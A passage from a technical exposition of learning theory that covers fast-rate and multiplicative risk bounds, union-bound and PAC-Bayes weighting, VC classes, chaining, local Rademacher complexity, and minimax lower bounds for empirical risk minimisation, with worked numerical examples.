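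*Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) explains why this form may be preferable. If the best spam filter in a class errs on 1% of messages, a guarantee of 1.1% plus a term of order 1/n is more useful than 1% plus a term of order 1/√n. In the example with a million hypotheses and 100,000 examples, ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 1.1% + 0.23%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 1% + 1.9%.

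Their paper, from November 2026, also has a proof that depends on the error being under the root. In marginal-nonuniform learning, the constants in a guarantee may depend on the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, but the guarantee must hold for every way of labelling them. An example is an email provider that has a fixed archive of messages and chooses the prediction task later. Devale and colleagues show that the rate for competing with L* itself is still 1/√n, even for a class of two hypotheses, so letting the constants depend on the inputs doesn't help. Competing with (1 + ε)·L* improves the rate to 1/n for every infinite class of finite VC dimension.

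The learner trains many candidate classifiers, each on a restricted part of the class, and then combines them using fresh data. The proof compares a good candidate with a hypothesis of risk p. The candidate's expected risk is at most p + B·√(p·z) + B·z, where B is a constant and z is a complexity divided by a sample size. Because p is under the root, B·√(p·z) is at most ε·p + B²z/(4ε), and the factor (1 + ε) on p absorbs the ε·p. If the term were √z instead, no multiple of p could absorb it, since p may be close to zero.

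For finite classes the rate is faster still. Let s be the smallest non-zero probability with which two hypotheses in the class disagree. Devale and colleagues prove that the expected risk of ERM is at most (1 + ε)·L* + N·exp(−ε²·s·n/19) for ε up to 1. Their argument, too, looks only at inputs on which h and h* disagree. If L(h) exceeds (1 + ε)·L*, then h* errs on less than a fraction 1/(2 + ε) of those inputs, which is below one half, so h rarely makes fewer errors than h* on the sample. The exponential term can still require a very large sample to become small. With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and s = 0.01, it stays above 1 until n reaches about 2.6 million.

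### Unequal weights

The learner can also divide δ unequally. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget" and gives each hypothesis h a share π(h) of it, where the shares are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The bound for h then fails with probability at most π(h)·δ, so by the union bound the probability that any of the bounds fails is still at most δ. In every inequality above, ln(1/π(h)) replaces ln N, which gives the Occam's razor bound. Equal shares of 1/N give back ln N, but unequal shares also work for countably infinite classes, for which ln N is infinite.

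The shares look like a Bayesian prior, and many authors call them one, but van Erven remarks that they need not reflect prior beliefs. The bound is valid for any shares fixed before seeing the data, and tight if a hypothesis with a large share fits well. It is not guaranteed to hold if the shares are chosen after seeing the data, for example by giving the whole budget to ERM's output.

Seldin's example is decision trees. There are 2 to the power 2ᵈ trees of depth d, one for each way of labelling the 2ᵈ leaves. He gives depth d a share of 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ and splits it equally among the trees of that depth, so ln(1/π) is 8.3 for a tree of depth 3 and 717 for a tree of depth 10. If each fits 100,000 examples without a mistake, the risk is at most 0.00011 for the shallow tree and 0.0072 for the deep one, at δ = 0.05. A learner should minimise the bound instead of the training error, since a much simpler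 tree may have a lower bound even if it makes a few more mistakes.

The weighting keeps the gain from small errors. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) gives a version, due to John Langford, which holds for all h at once:

kl(L̂(h), L(h)) ≤ (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. For p > q it is at least (p−q)²/(2p), so this inequality implies L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √(2·L(h)·x), where x is its right-hand side. A multiplicative form follows as before. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) has one with a free parameter λ > 1/2, in which L(h) is at most (L̂(h) + λx)/(1 − 1/(2λ)).

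Weights can also be based on description length. A hypothesis specified by a compressed file of b bits gets weight 2⁻ᵇ, and these weights add up to at most 1 as long as no file is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/π) is about 0.69b, however many parameters the hypothesis has. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), bounds based on the storage size of the trained model are non-vacuous even for neural networks with billions of parameters. For a network that fits a million examples perfectly and compresses to 100,000 bits, Hoeffding's inequality with these weights bounds the risk by 0.19, and the argument for hypotheses without training mistakes bounds it by 0.07.

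### What the union bound wastes

The sum S of the failure probabilities is a good estimate of the probability of at least one failure if failures are rare and independent. Kakade, in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities*, shows that the true probability is then at least S − S²/2. For S = 0.05 this lower bound is about 0.049, so the union bound is nearly exact. But if all N failures happen on the same samples, the true probability is S/N, and the union bound is too large by a factor of N.

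Hypothesis classes used in practice contain many hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis labels an input 1 if it exceeds that hypothesis's threshold. If there are a million equally spaced thresholds, two neighbouring hypotheses disagree on one input in a million, so with probability about 90% they label all 100,000 training examples identically. A sample that gives a misleading error estimate for one almost always does so for the other, but the union bound adds both failure probabilities in full, as if the hypotheses were unrelated. Van Erven calls the bound "quite crude" for hypotheses with very similar losses.

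In this example the waste is modest because ln N is only 13.8, but it grows as the thresholds move closer together. With a trillion thresholds, ln N is 27.6 and the bound at L* = 0 is about 80% larger, although the new thresholds are so close to the old ones that the learner's task has hardly changed. If every number between 0 and 1 can be a threshold, ln N is infinite and the union bound over hypotheses gives no guarantee.

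## What happens when the class is infinite?

If every number between 0 and 1 can be a threshold, the class is infinite, but it can label m different inputs in only m + 1 ways, because moving a threshold changes no label until it passes an input. For m = 200,000, ln(m + 1) is 12.2, which is less than ln N for a class of a million thresholds (13.8). A guarantee for an infinite class can therefore depend on the number of labellings instead of the number of hypotheses. The relative deviation method uses only this count. Localisation, combined with a technique called chaining, also uses the fact that many labellings are nearly the same, which reduces the logarithm in the square-root term.

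### Counting labellings

The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that a class produces on m inputs. It equals 2ᵐ when m is at most the VC dimension d. For larger m, Sauer's lemma bounds Π(m) by the number of subsets of m points with at most d elements, which is at most (em/d)ᵈ.

The proof shows by induction on m that any collection S of labellings of m points shatters at least |S| sets of points, counting the empty set. S shatters a set if it labels the points in that set in all possible ways. We pick one of the m points and split S into S₀, the labellings that give it a 0, and S₁, those that give it a 1. By induction, S₀ shatters at least |S₀| sets among the other m − 1 points, and S₁ at least |S₁|. S shatters all of these sets too. If S₀ and S₁ both shatter the same set, S also shatters that set with the picked point added, so S shatters at least |S₀| + |S₁|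 = |S| sets in total. A class of VC dimension d shatters no set of more than d points, which gives the lemma.

For d = 45 and m = 200,000, the logarithm of the bound is 423. The class of all possible labellings, as in the birthday example, contains 2ᵐ labellings, and the logarithm of that number is about 138,600.

### The ghost sample and relative deviation

A union bound over the labellings of the training sample does not work directly, because two hypotheses that agree on the whole sample can have very different risks. The proof therefore replaces the risk with L̂′(h), the error rate of h on a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. Like the training error, L̂′(h) depends on only finitely many labels. The second sample is used only in the proof, and *Statistical Learning Theory* explains that it is called a ghost sample because nobody needs to draw it.

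The theorem compares the gap L(h) − L̂(h) with √L(h), as the optimistic inequality in Panchenko's lectures does. For every ε > 0,

P( some h has L(h) − L̂(h) > ε·√L(h) ) ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/4).

Vapnik gave the first version of the bound, and Anthony and Shawe-Taylor improved its constant in 1993. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, give a detailed proof because they found the earlier ones incomplete.

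The proof begins with a hypothesis h that violates the inequality, so that L(h) − L̂(h) > ε√L(h). Since L̂(h) cannot be negative, L(h) > ε². We can assume ε² > 1/n, because otherwise the right-hand side of the theorem is above 1 and the theorem holds trivially. So h makes more than one mistake on average on the ghost sample, which implies that the number of mistakes there is at least its mean with probability above 1/4. According to Cortes and colleagues, Greenberg and Mohri were the first in machine learning to prove this seemingly obvious fact. The constant 1/4 is the best possible. With two trials and a success probability just above 1/2, the mean is just above 1, so reaching it takes two successes, which happens with probability just above 1/4.

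When L̂′(h) ≥ L(h), the two samples disagree markedly:

L̂′(h) − L̂(h) > ε·√( (L̂(h) + L̂′(h) + 1/n)/2 ).

The left side divided by the root increases with L̂′(h) and decreases with L̂(h), so the least favourable case is L̂′ = L and L̂ = L − ε√L. In that case the left side is ε√L and the root is below √L, so their ratio exceeds ε. The probability that some h violates the theorem's inequality is therefore at most four times the probability that some h shows this disagreement between the two samples.

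We fix the 2n examples, pair the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two. Swapping doesn't change any probabilities, since the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Let M be the number of mistakes that h makes on all 2n examples. Swaps don't change M or the right-hand side above. The left-hand side becomes 1/n times a sum of random signs, one for each pair in which h errs on exactly one example. There are at most M such pairs, so by Hoeffding's inequality the sum reaches t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2M)). The relevant t is at least nε√(M/(2n)), so t² is at least nε²M/2, and the probability is at most exp(−nε²/4).

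This cancellation is the reason for dividing by √L(h). Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sum whose terms are zero wherever h is right on both examples, so if h rarely errs, the sum has few nonzero terms.

The disagreement depends only on how h labels the 2n inputs, so the union bound needs to cover at most Π(2n) cases, which completes the proof. Let

a = ( d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) )/n.

Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ 2√(L(h)·a). The corresponding bound for a finite class was √(2·L(h)·ln(N/δ)/n). The bound for the infinite class has d·ln(2en/d) in place of ln N and a slightly larger constant, but is otherwise the same. K is now d·ln(n/d), up to constants, plus ln(1/δ).

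Solving the quadratic inequality as before gives L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2√(L̂(h)·a) + 4a. Cortes and colleagues prove a companion inequality with L and L̂ exchanged, which needs its own argument because the two directions are not symmetric. Applying the first inequality to ĥ and the second to h*, and using L̂(ĥ) ≤ L̂(h*), we get

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 4√(L*·a) + 12a

for ERM, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For d = 45, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, a is 0.0043. A hypothesis with no training mistakes then has a risk of at most 1.7%. If L* = 0.01, however, the bound on ERM's excess risk is 0.078, almost eight times L*, and most of it comes from the term 12a.

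Part of the loss can be avoided by making the ghost sample larger than the training sample. Its empirical risk is then closer to the true risk, and the logarithm of the growth function bound rises only a little. With a ghost sample ten times as large as the training sample, the rise is d·ln 5.5, or about 1.7d. Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, gets better constants by allowing a second sample of any size, which he calls a shadow sample, and by improving the variance term. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) finds that the best ghost sample for relative deviation bounds is very large, larger than for bounds on the plain gap L(h) − L̂(h), and that choosing its size well matters more for relative deviation bounds. These changes do not remove the factor ln(n/d).

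### Rademacher complexity

That factor comes from the union bound, which is as loose for similar labellings as it is for similar hypotheses. To measure what similar labellings contribute together, we need a quantity defined over the whole class at once.

The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well the errors of its hypotheses can match random noise. For each of the n training examples, a fair coin toss sets σᵢ to +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and eᵢ(h) is 1 if h mislabels example i and 0 otherwise. The complexity is the average, over samples and coin tosses, of the largest value of (1/n)·Σσᵢeᵢ(h) over all h in the class. For a single hypothesis it is 0, because the signs cancel on average. If the class can produce every labelling of the sample, some hypothesis errs exactly where the coin shows heads, and the complexity is 1/2.

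The largest gap L(h) − L̂(h) in the class is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity. The proof again uses the ghost sample. Since L(h) is the average of L̂′(h), the largest gap is on average no bigger than the largest difference L̂′(h) − L̂(h). Randomly swapping the paired points in the two samples puts a sign σᵢ in front of each pair's difference. The sum then splits into one part for each sample, and the maximum of each part averages to the Rademacher complexity. For the class with every labelling, twice the complexity is 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

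Suppose the errors of M hypotheses are fixed and each hypothesis errs on at most a fraction r of the n examples. Then the signed average for each has a standard deviation of at most √(r/n), and the expected value of the largest average is at most √(2r·ln M/n). This is the union bound for an expectation instead of a probability. With r = 1 and all the labellings of the sample, it gives about √(d·ln(n/d)/n), which still has the factor ln(n/d).

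### Chaining

Chaining is a union bound applied to successively finer approximations of the class. Consider thresholds with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and choose grids of 4, 16, 64, … thresholds, so that neighbours in the k-th grid are about 4⁻ᵏ apart. A path to any threshold starts in the coarsest grid and moves to the nearest point in each finer one. The threshold's error is the error at the starting point plus the changes along the path. The k-th move affects roughly a fraction 4⁻ᵏ of the examples, so the change it makes has a random deviation of about 2⁻ᵏ/√n. There are about 4ᵏ possible k-th moves, and a union bound over them multiplies this deviation by about √(2·ln 4ᵏ), which grows only like √k. Because the deviations halve at every level, the total stays below a constant times 1/√n, however fine the last grid is.

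*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives the argument for any class of VC dimension d. The distance between two hypotheses is the square root of the fraction of training examples on which they differ. By a 1995 theorem of David Haussler, a set of hypotheses that are all more than u apart has at most (C/u)²ᵈ members for every n, where C is a constant. The moves at scale u = 2⁻ᵏ therefore contribute at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ·√(d(k+1)/n). The sum of 2⁻ᵏ·√(k+1) over all k is 2.7, so the Rademacher complexity is of order √(d/n), with no logarithmic factor.

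Ben-David and colleagues credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974) with the first general bounds for the agnostic case. Haussler's 1992 bound still had an extra logarithmic factor in the sample size. Talagrand's chaining bounds removed it in 1994, showing that ERM needs a sample size of order d/ε² for an excess risk of ε, where d is the VC dimension. This order is optimal, so the result settled the agnostic case when L* is large.

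### Localisation and fixed points

Chaining alone cannot give a rate better than 1/√n, because the Rademacher complexity covers the whole class. The class includes hypotheses that err half the time, whose error rates fluctuate most across samples, although ERM will almost never choose one of them when L* is small. In *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005), Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson restrict the complexity to hypotheses with small errors, an idea they trace to Massart and to Koltchinskii and Panchenko, among others.

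Their starting point is a version of Bernstein's inequality for a whole class. If the loss of every member has a variance of at most r, then with probability at least 1 − δ no gap L(h) − L̂(h) exceeds

2(1+α)·R + √(2r·ln(1/δ)/n) + (1/3 + 1/α)·ln(1/δ)/n,

where R is the Rademacher complexity and α > 0 is arbitrary. It rests on a concentration inequality that Talagrand proved for the largest deviation in a class. For a class with one member, R = 0, and letting α grow gives exactly Bernstein's inequality. The confidence term ln(1/δ) stands apart from the complexity, so a small δ does not multiply d.

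The local complexity ψ(r) is the Rademacher complexity of the part of the class with risk at most r. Bartlett and colleagues enlarge this part slightly. For each hypothesis whose risk exceeds r, they include its error indicator, scaled down until its mean square is r. These scaled copies make ψ sub-root, meaning that as r grows, ψ(r) does not decrease and ψ(r)/√r does not increase. The ratio does not increase because, for r₁ < r₂, multiplying the best function at level r₂ by √(r₁/r₂) gives a function at level r₁, so ψ(r₁) is at least √(r₁/r₂)·ψ(r₂).

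A sub-root function ψ grows no faster than √r, so ψ(r) is above r when r is small and below it when r is large. The two are equal at exactly one positive value, the fixed point r*. If all relevant risks are at most r, the local complexity limits the deviations to about ψ(r). Substituting this limit back in repeatedly, as for a finite class, brings it down to r*. Each application of ψ reduces the ratio of the current value to r* to its square root or less, so the sequence converges fast. Starting from r = 1 with r* = 0.0027, six applications bring the value within 10% of r*.

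The theorem then says that for any κ > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

L(h) ≤ (κ/(κ−1))·L̂(h) + 6κ·r* + (11 + 5κ)·ln(1/δ)/n.

A version without the scaled copies has 704 instead of 6.

To prove it, we choose a level r ≥ r* and multiply the errors of every hypothesis with risk above r by r/L(h). All variances are now at most r, so the Bernstein inequality for classes applies to the rescaled class. Its complexity is at most ψ(r), which by the sub-root property is at most √(r·r*). The inequality therefore bounds the gaps between true and empirical risk in the rescaled class by a quantity V that grows like √r, so V is at most r/κ if r is a large enough multiple of κ²·(r* + ln(1/δ)/n). A hypothesis with risk at most r was not rescaled, so it satisfies L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ r/κ, which is of order κ·(r* + ln(1/δ)/n). For any other hypothesis, undoing the rescaling multiplies the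 gap by L(h)/r, so the gap is at most L(h)/κ. Rearranging gives L(h) ≤ (κ/(κ−1))·L̂(h).

For ERM, L̂(ĥ) is at most L̂(h*), which is close to L* by Bernstein's inequality for the single hypothesis h*. The theorem then bounds the excess risk by roughly L*/(κ−1) + κ·r*, and κ = 1 + √(L*/r*) balances the two parts. The result is

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + c·( √(L*·r*) + r* ),

provided that r* includes a term of order ln(1/δ)/n. This is the two-part bound with r* in place of K/n. For a finite class ψ(r) is about √(2r·ln N/n), so r* is about 2·ln N/n, and the theorem of the previous section comes back with other constants.

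### The local complexity of a VC class

For a class of VC dimension d, chaining now starts at the scale √r instead of 1, because all hypotheses with risk at most r are within √r of the function that is zero everywhere. Haussler's theorem allows about (1/r)ᵈ clearly different hypotheses at that scale. The first moves therefore cost √(r·d·ln(1/r)/n), and the finer ones add only a constant factor. So ψ(r) is of order

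√( r·d·ln(1/r)/n ).

The logarithm appears when a class has many low-risk hypotheses whose errors don't overlap. For intervals on the line, with inputs uniform on [0, 1] and every label 0, the hypotheses with risk at most r are the intervals of length at most r, and about 1/r of them are disjoint. Chaining can't help with these, and the largest of their deviations is about √(2r·ln(1/r)/n). If the class is instead the thresholds and a threshold generates the labels, the thresholds with risk at most r all lie within r of it, so their errors overlap and the local complexity is of order √(r/n). For noiseless labels, *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) shows that any bound covering all ERM learners must be at least of order ln(min(n, s))/n. The star number s is the largest number of points for which the class contains some hypothesis and, for each point, another hypothesis that differs from it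 there and at none of the others. It is infinite for intervals and 2 for thresholds, so this lower bound is of order ln(n)/n for intervals and 1/n for thresholds.

Setting ψ(r) = r and dropping constants gives r = d·ln(1/r)/n, so r* is of order d·ln(n/d)/n. For d = 45 and n = 100,000, the solution is 0.0027, about six times d/n.

With this r*, the square-root term in the ERM bound becomes √(L*·d·ln(n/d)/n), which is no better than relative deviation. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions their bound may not improve much on earlier ones. The bound is weak because r* describes hypotheses with risk near d/n. If L* = 0.01, the hypotheses that ERM might choose have risks near 0.01, where the logarithm is ln(1/L*) = 4.6 instead of ln(n/d) = 7.7.

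### The guarantee for ERM

Peeling divides the class into slices with risks between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on, so that each hypothesis is bounded at the right level. Within each slice, the Bernstein inequality for classes gives a deviation of order √(r·(d·ln(1/r) + ln(1/δ))/n) plus a linear term, where r is the level of the slice. A union bound over the slices adds very little if the j-th slice gets the share 1/(j(j+1)) of δ. For example, a risk of 0.01 falls in the seventh slice, where the union bound adds ln 56 = 4.0 to a complexity term of 45·ln 100 = 207. Below a risk of about d·ln(n/d)/n, the linear term covers the whole deviation.

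Hanneke and colleagues state the resulting theorem, which they derive from work by Li, Long and Srinivasan published in 2001. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ C·( √( L(h)·(d·ln(1/L(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n ),

and the output of ERM therefore satisfies

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ C·( √( L*·(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n ).

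The second inequality follows from the first in the same way as for a finite class. Compared with the two-part bound for K = d + ln(1/δ), the ERM bound has an extra factor of ln(1/L*) inside the root and of ln(n/d) in the linear term. Both factors multiply only d, not ln(1/δ), as Mathiasen and colleagues note. When L* is a constant such as 0.2, ln(1/L*) is also constant, and the bound agrees with the √(d/n) that chaining gives for the whole class. When L* falls to d/n, the two logarithms are equal.

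### What the logarithms cost

The table uses the linear rule from the first section, with d = 45, δ = 0.01 and n = 100,000. All constants are set to 1, so it compares only the shapes of the bounds. The relative deviation column uses K = d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) = 351 in both terms. The localisation column gives Hanneke and colleagues' bound for ERM. The column without logarithms uses K = d + ln(1/δ) = 49.6.

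| Best error L* | Without logarithms | Localisation | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.0081 | 0.0094 |
| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

For very small L*, the linear term dominates, and relative deviation and localisation both give bounds up to seven times as large as the bound without logarithms. Localisation helps most when L* is moderate. At L* = 0.1, localisation gives 0.014, while relative deviation gives 0.022, which is no better than the worst-case √(K/n) that ignores L*.

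The gap between localisation and relative deviation widens as n grows. At L* = 0.01, localisation makes the square-root term 2.1 times as large as it would be without logarithms, whatever n is. For relative deviation, the factor is 2.7 at n = 100,000 and 3.9 at n = 1 billion. Reaching an excess risk of 0.0027 at the same L* takes 100,000 examples without logarithms, about 560,000 with localisation, and about 910,000 with relative deviation.

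ERM can do better than its general guarantee if the good hypotheses resemble one another. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) has a bound of the same shape in which a variance σ² of the near-optimal hypotheses replaces L*, both in front of d and inside the logarithm. Hanneke and colleagues describe a case in which this removes the logarithm from the square-root term. Suppose that any two near-optimal hypotheses disagree on at most a fraction L*/ln(1/L*) of inputs, which is 0.2% for L* = 0.01. It is then enough to bound one hypothesis's error directly and bound how much the others differ from it, since those differences involve few examples. With σ² = 0.0022, the product σ²·ln(1/σ²) is 0.013, close to L*, whereas L*·ln(1/L*) is 0.046. The square-root term is therefore 1.15 times √(L*·d/n) instead of 2.15 times.

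## Can any learner beat this bound?

No learner can beat the two-part bound by more than a constant factor on every distribution. Take any learner, even an improper one or one that makes random choices. For all d, n, δ and L* outside a few trivial ranges, there is a class of VC dimension d and a distribution with best error L* for which, with probability at least δ,

L(ĥ) − L* ≥ c·( √(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

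where c > 0 is a universal constant. The right-hand side is the two-part expression with K = d + ln(1/δ), without the logarithms in ERM's guarantee.

Mathiasen and colleagues trace this result to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, who proved its ingredients in the 1990s but did not state the inequality in this form. Mathiasen and colleagues explain in a footnote how to combine the ingredients.

Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, sharpened the version for the expected excess risk, improving the constants in some earlier bounds by a factor of more than 1,000. In that version the class can be any class of VC dimension d ≥ 2. For 0 < L* ≤ 1/2 and every learner, some distribution with best error L* makes the expected excess risk at least

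the larger of √(L*·(d−1)/(32n)) and 2(d−1)/(27n),

provided that n is at least 4d/(9(1−2L*)²).

### Almost fair coins

The square-root term comes from labels that are nearly random. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, spread a small total probability q evenly over d inputs that the class can label in all possible ways. One more such input takes the remaining probability 1 − q and always has the label 0. (The class then has VC dimension d + 1, which affects only the constants.)

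At each of the d inputs, one label has probability (1+γ)/2 and the other (1−γ)/2, and the learner does not know which is likelier. The best classifier predicts the likelier label at every input, so its error is L* = q(1−γ)/2, or about q/2 when γ is small. This classifier belongs to the class, so an improper learner has no advantage.

The sample contains about k = nq/d flips of each coin. The likelier label leads by kγ flips on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. If γ is about 1/√k, the lead is only one standard deviation, and the wrong label will often be ahead. Each coin that the learner gets wrong costs γq/d. If it gets a constant fraction of them wrong, the excess risk is of order

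qγ = q/√k = √(qd/n) ≈ √(2L*·d/n).

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.01, q is about 0.02 and the learner sees each coin about 20 times. A bias of γ = 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 is hard to detect from so few flips, and a learner that got half the directions wrong would have an excess risk of about 0.002. Making L* exactly 0.01 requires q = 0.025 and γ = 0.2, which gives 25 flips per coin. The majority of 25 flips of a 60:40 coin is wrong 15% of the time, so predicting the majority label has an expected excess risk of about 0.0008.

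To show that no learner can do much better, fix all the directions except that of one coin. Let P₊(s) and P₋(s) be the probabilities of a sample s when this coin favours the label 1 and when it favours 0. For each s, the learner's prediction is wrong in one of the two cases, so its two error probabilities add up to at least Σ min(P₊(s), P₋(s)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ √(P₊(s)·P₋(s)))² ≤ Σ min(P₊, P₋) · Σ max(P₊, P₋) ≤ 2·Σ min(P₊, P₋).

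The sum on the left factorises, because the examples are independent. Each example contributes a factor 1 − (q/d)(1 − √(1−γ²)), or about 1 − (q/d)γ²/2. If the direction is chosen by a fair coin toss, the learner therefore gets it wrong with probability at least about

¼·exp(−kγ²),

which is 9% when γ = 1/√k. The same holds for every coin, so the expected excess risk, averaged over all possible directions, is at least 0.09·qγ. Some particular set of directions must be at least as bad as the average. In the example this gives a lower bound of about 0.0005, while Audibert's formula gives 0.0006.

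A larger bias γ makes each mistake add more to the excess risk but makes mistakes rarer. If γ = z/√k, the majority is wrong with roughly the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The expected excess risk per coin is proportional to z times this probability. This product is largest at z = 0.75, where it equals 0.17. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, prove that this constant is exact when L* is unrestricted and all the probability is on the coins. As n/d grows, the lower bound on the worst-case expected excess risk approaches 0.17·√(d/n), and ERM attains it when the class consists of all labellings of d inputs.

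That class also shows that ln N is the right measure of complexity for some finite classes, since it has N = 2ᵈ members and so ln N ≈ 0.69d.

The coin construction fails when L* is close to 1/2. If L* = 0.499, a learner that guesses at random has an excess risk of 0.001, whereas √(L*·d/n) is 0.022 for d = 10 and n = 10,000. This is why Audibert's condition on n contains the factor (1−2L*)².

### How often the learner fails

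A lower bound on the expected excess risk does not show how often the excess risk is large. Devroye and Lugosi first derive a weak lower bound on how often this happens, using the fact that the excess risk never exceeds 1. In the example, an expected excess of 0.0005 would guarantee an excess of at least 0.00025 on only about 1 sample in 4,000.

Mathiasen and colleagues indicate that this can be fixed by tracking how much error the coins can add. In the example, the coins add at most qγ = 0.005, which happens when the learner gets every coin wrong. The mean error they add is at least 9% of that maximum, so the added error is at least half its mean with probability at least about 4.5%. This 4.5% does not depend on d, n or L*.

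For smaller δ, a single coin is enough. Put the whole probability q on it, so that the learner sees it nq times. The learner gets it wrong with probability at least about ¼·exp(−nqγ²). Setting this equal to δ gives γ = √(ln(1/(4δ))/(nq)), and the cost of a wrong guess is

qγ = √(q·ln(1/(4δ))/n) ≈ √(2L*·ln(1/(4δ))/n).

This limit does not depend on d. Devroye and Lugosi prove a version with explicit constants. For any learner and any ε ≤ L* ≤ 1/4, there is a distribution on which the excess risk is at least ε with probability at least ¼·exp(−4nε²/L*). When L* = 0.01, every learner therefore needs at least 8,000 examples to keep the excess risk below 0.001 with 99% confidence, for any VC dimension of at least 2.

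The larger of the many-coin and single-coin bounds is at least half their sum, so the two combine into one bound with d + ln(1/δ) under the root.

### Inputs that the sample misses

The linear term does not need noise. Suppose that L* = 0, that d inputs have probability w each, and that each has a fixed label that the learner does not know. One more input again takes the rest of the probability. The sample misses a given input with probability (1−w)ⁿ, and the learner can then only guess its label. If fair coin tosses set the labels, the expected risk is at least

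d·w·(1−w)ⁿ/2.

The best choice is w = 1/(n+1), for which (1−w)ⁿ is at least 1/e, so the expected risk is at least d/(2e(n+1)). On average, the sample misses more than a third of these inputs, and each missed input adds about 1/n to the risk if the learner guesses its label wrong. Devroye and Lugosi also show that, for n ≥ 15 and any learner, there is some such distribution on which the learner's risk is at least (d−1)/(12n) with probability at least 1/20.

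The confidence term comes from a distribution that gives a single input probability ln(1/δ)/n. The sample misses this input with probability about δ, and the learner then guesses its label wrong half of the time.

In the birthday example, the sample misses each of the 2n students with probability (1 − 1/(2n))ⁿ, or about 0.61. If the birthdays are random, the expected risk of any learner, not only ERM, is therefore at least 0.30. This lower bound approaches 1/2 as the number of students grows with n fixed. A class of infinite VC dimension contains such an example for every n, so no learner has a useful guarantee that holds for all distributions on these classes, even if L* = 0.

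The table compares Audibert's lower bound on the expected excess risk with √(L*·d/n) + d/n, for d = 45 and n = 100,000.

| Best error L* | Lower bound for every learner | Two-part expression with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00008 | 0.00045 |
| 0.001 | 0.00012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0072 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 5 to 10. The first row shows that the constant in an upper bound of this form cannot be much below 0.2, whereas the constant in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is 2·10⁸.

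### A different bad distribution for every sample size

The excess risk on any one distribution can shrink faster than the lower bound, because the bias of the coins in the lower bound depends on n. If we keep the 60:40 coins from the example and increase n from 10,000 to 100,000, the learner sees each coin 250 times. The majority is then wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and the expected excess risk falls from 0.0008 to below 0.000005. For the lower bound to hold at the new sample size, the coins must be closer to fair.

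Massart and Nédélec (2006) note in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* that the worst distributions have label probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2, and assumptions that exclude them allow faster rates.

However, the worst-case rate can persist even when the distribution and labelling function stay fixed as the sample grows. In *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, Antos and Lugosi consider noiseless labels and classes described by k parameters, including half-spaces, balls and a class of neural networks. They show that for any sequence of learning rules, one for each sample size, there is a single distribution and a single labelling function for which the expected error exceeds a constant times k/n for infinitely many n.

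### Learners that must choose from the class

In the coin construction the class contains every labelling of the relevant inputs, so a proper learner is at no disadvantage. For other classes it can be. Hanneke and colleagues prove that there is a constant C such that, for every L* between C·d·ln(n/d)/n and 1/C, some class of VC dimension d is hard for every proper learner. On some distribution with best error L*, the learner's excess risk is at least a constant times

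√( L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n )

with probability at least 1/16. Since ERM is proper, the logarithm in the square-root term of its guarantee is not an artefact of the proof. Before this result, nobody had shown that an optimal learner has to be improper when L* > 0.

The construction uses u inputs, where u is about d/L*. The correct label is always 1, and the class contains every hypothesis that assigns 0 to exactly d inputs and 1 to the rest. An improper learner can output the classifier that always predicts 1, which is outside the class and makes no errors, but a proper learner has to choose d inputs to get wrong.

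The distribution has d light inputs with probability (1−α)/u each, and every other input has probability slightly above 1/u. The learner doesn't know which inputs are light. The best hypothesis errs on exactly the light inputs, so L* = (1−α)·d/u. The learner's best strategy is to err on the d inputs that appear least often in the sample.

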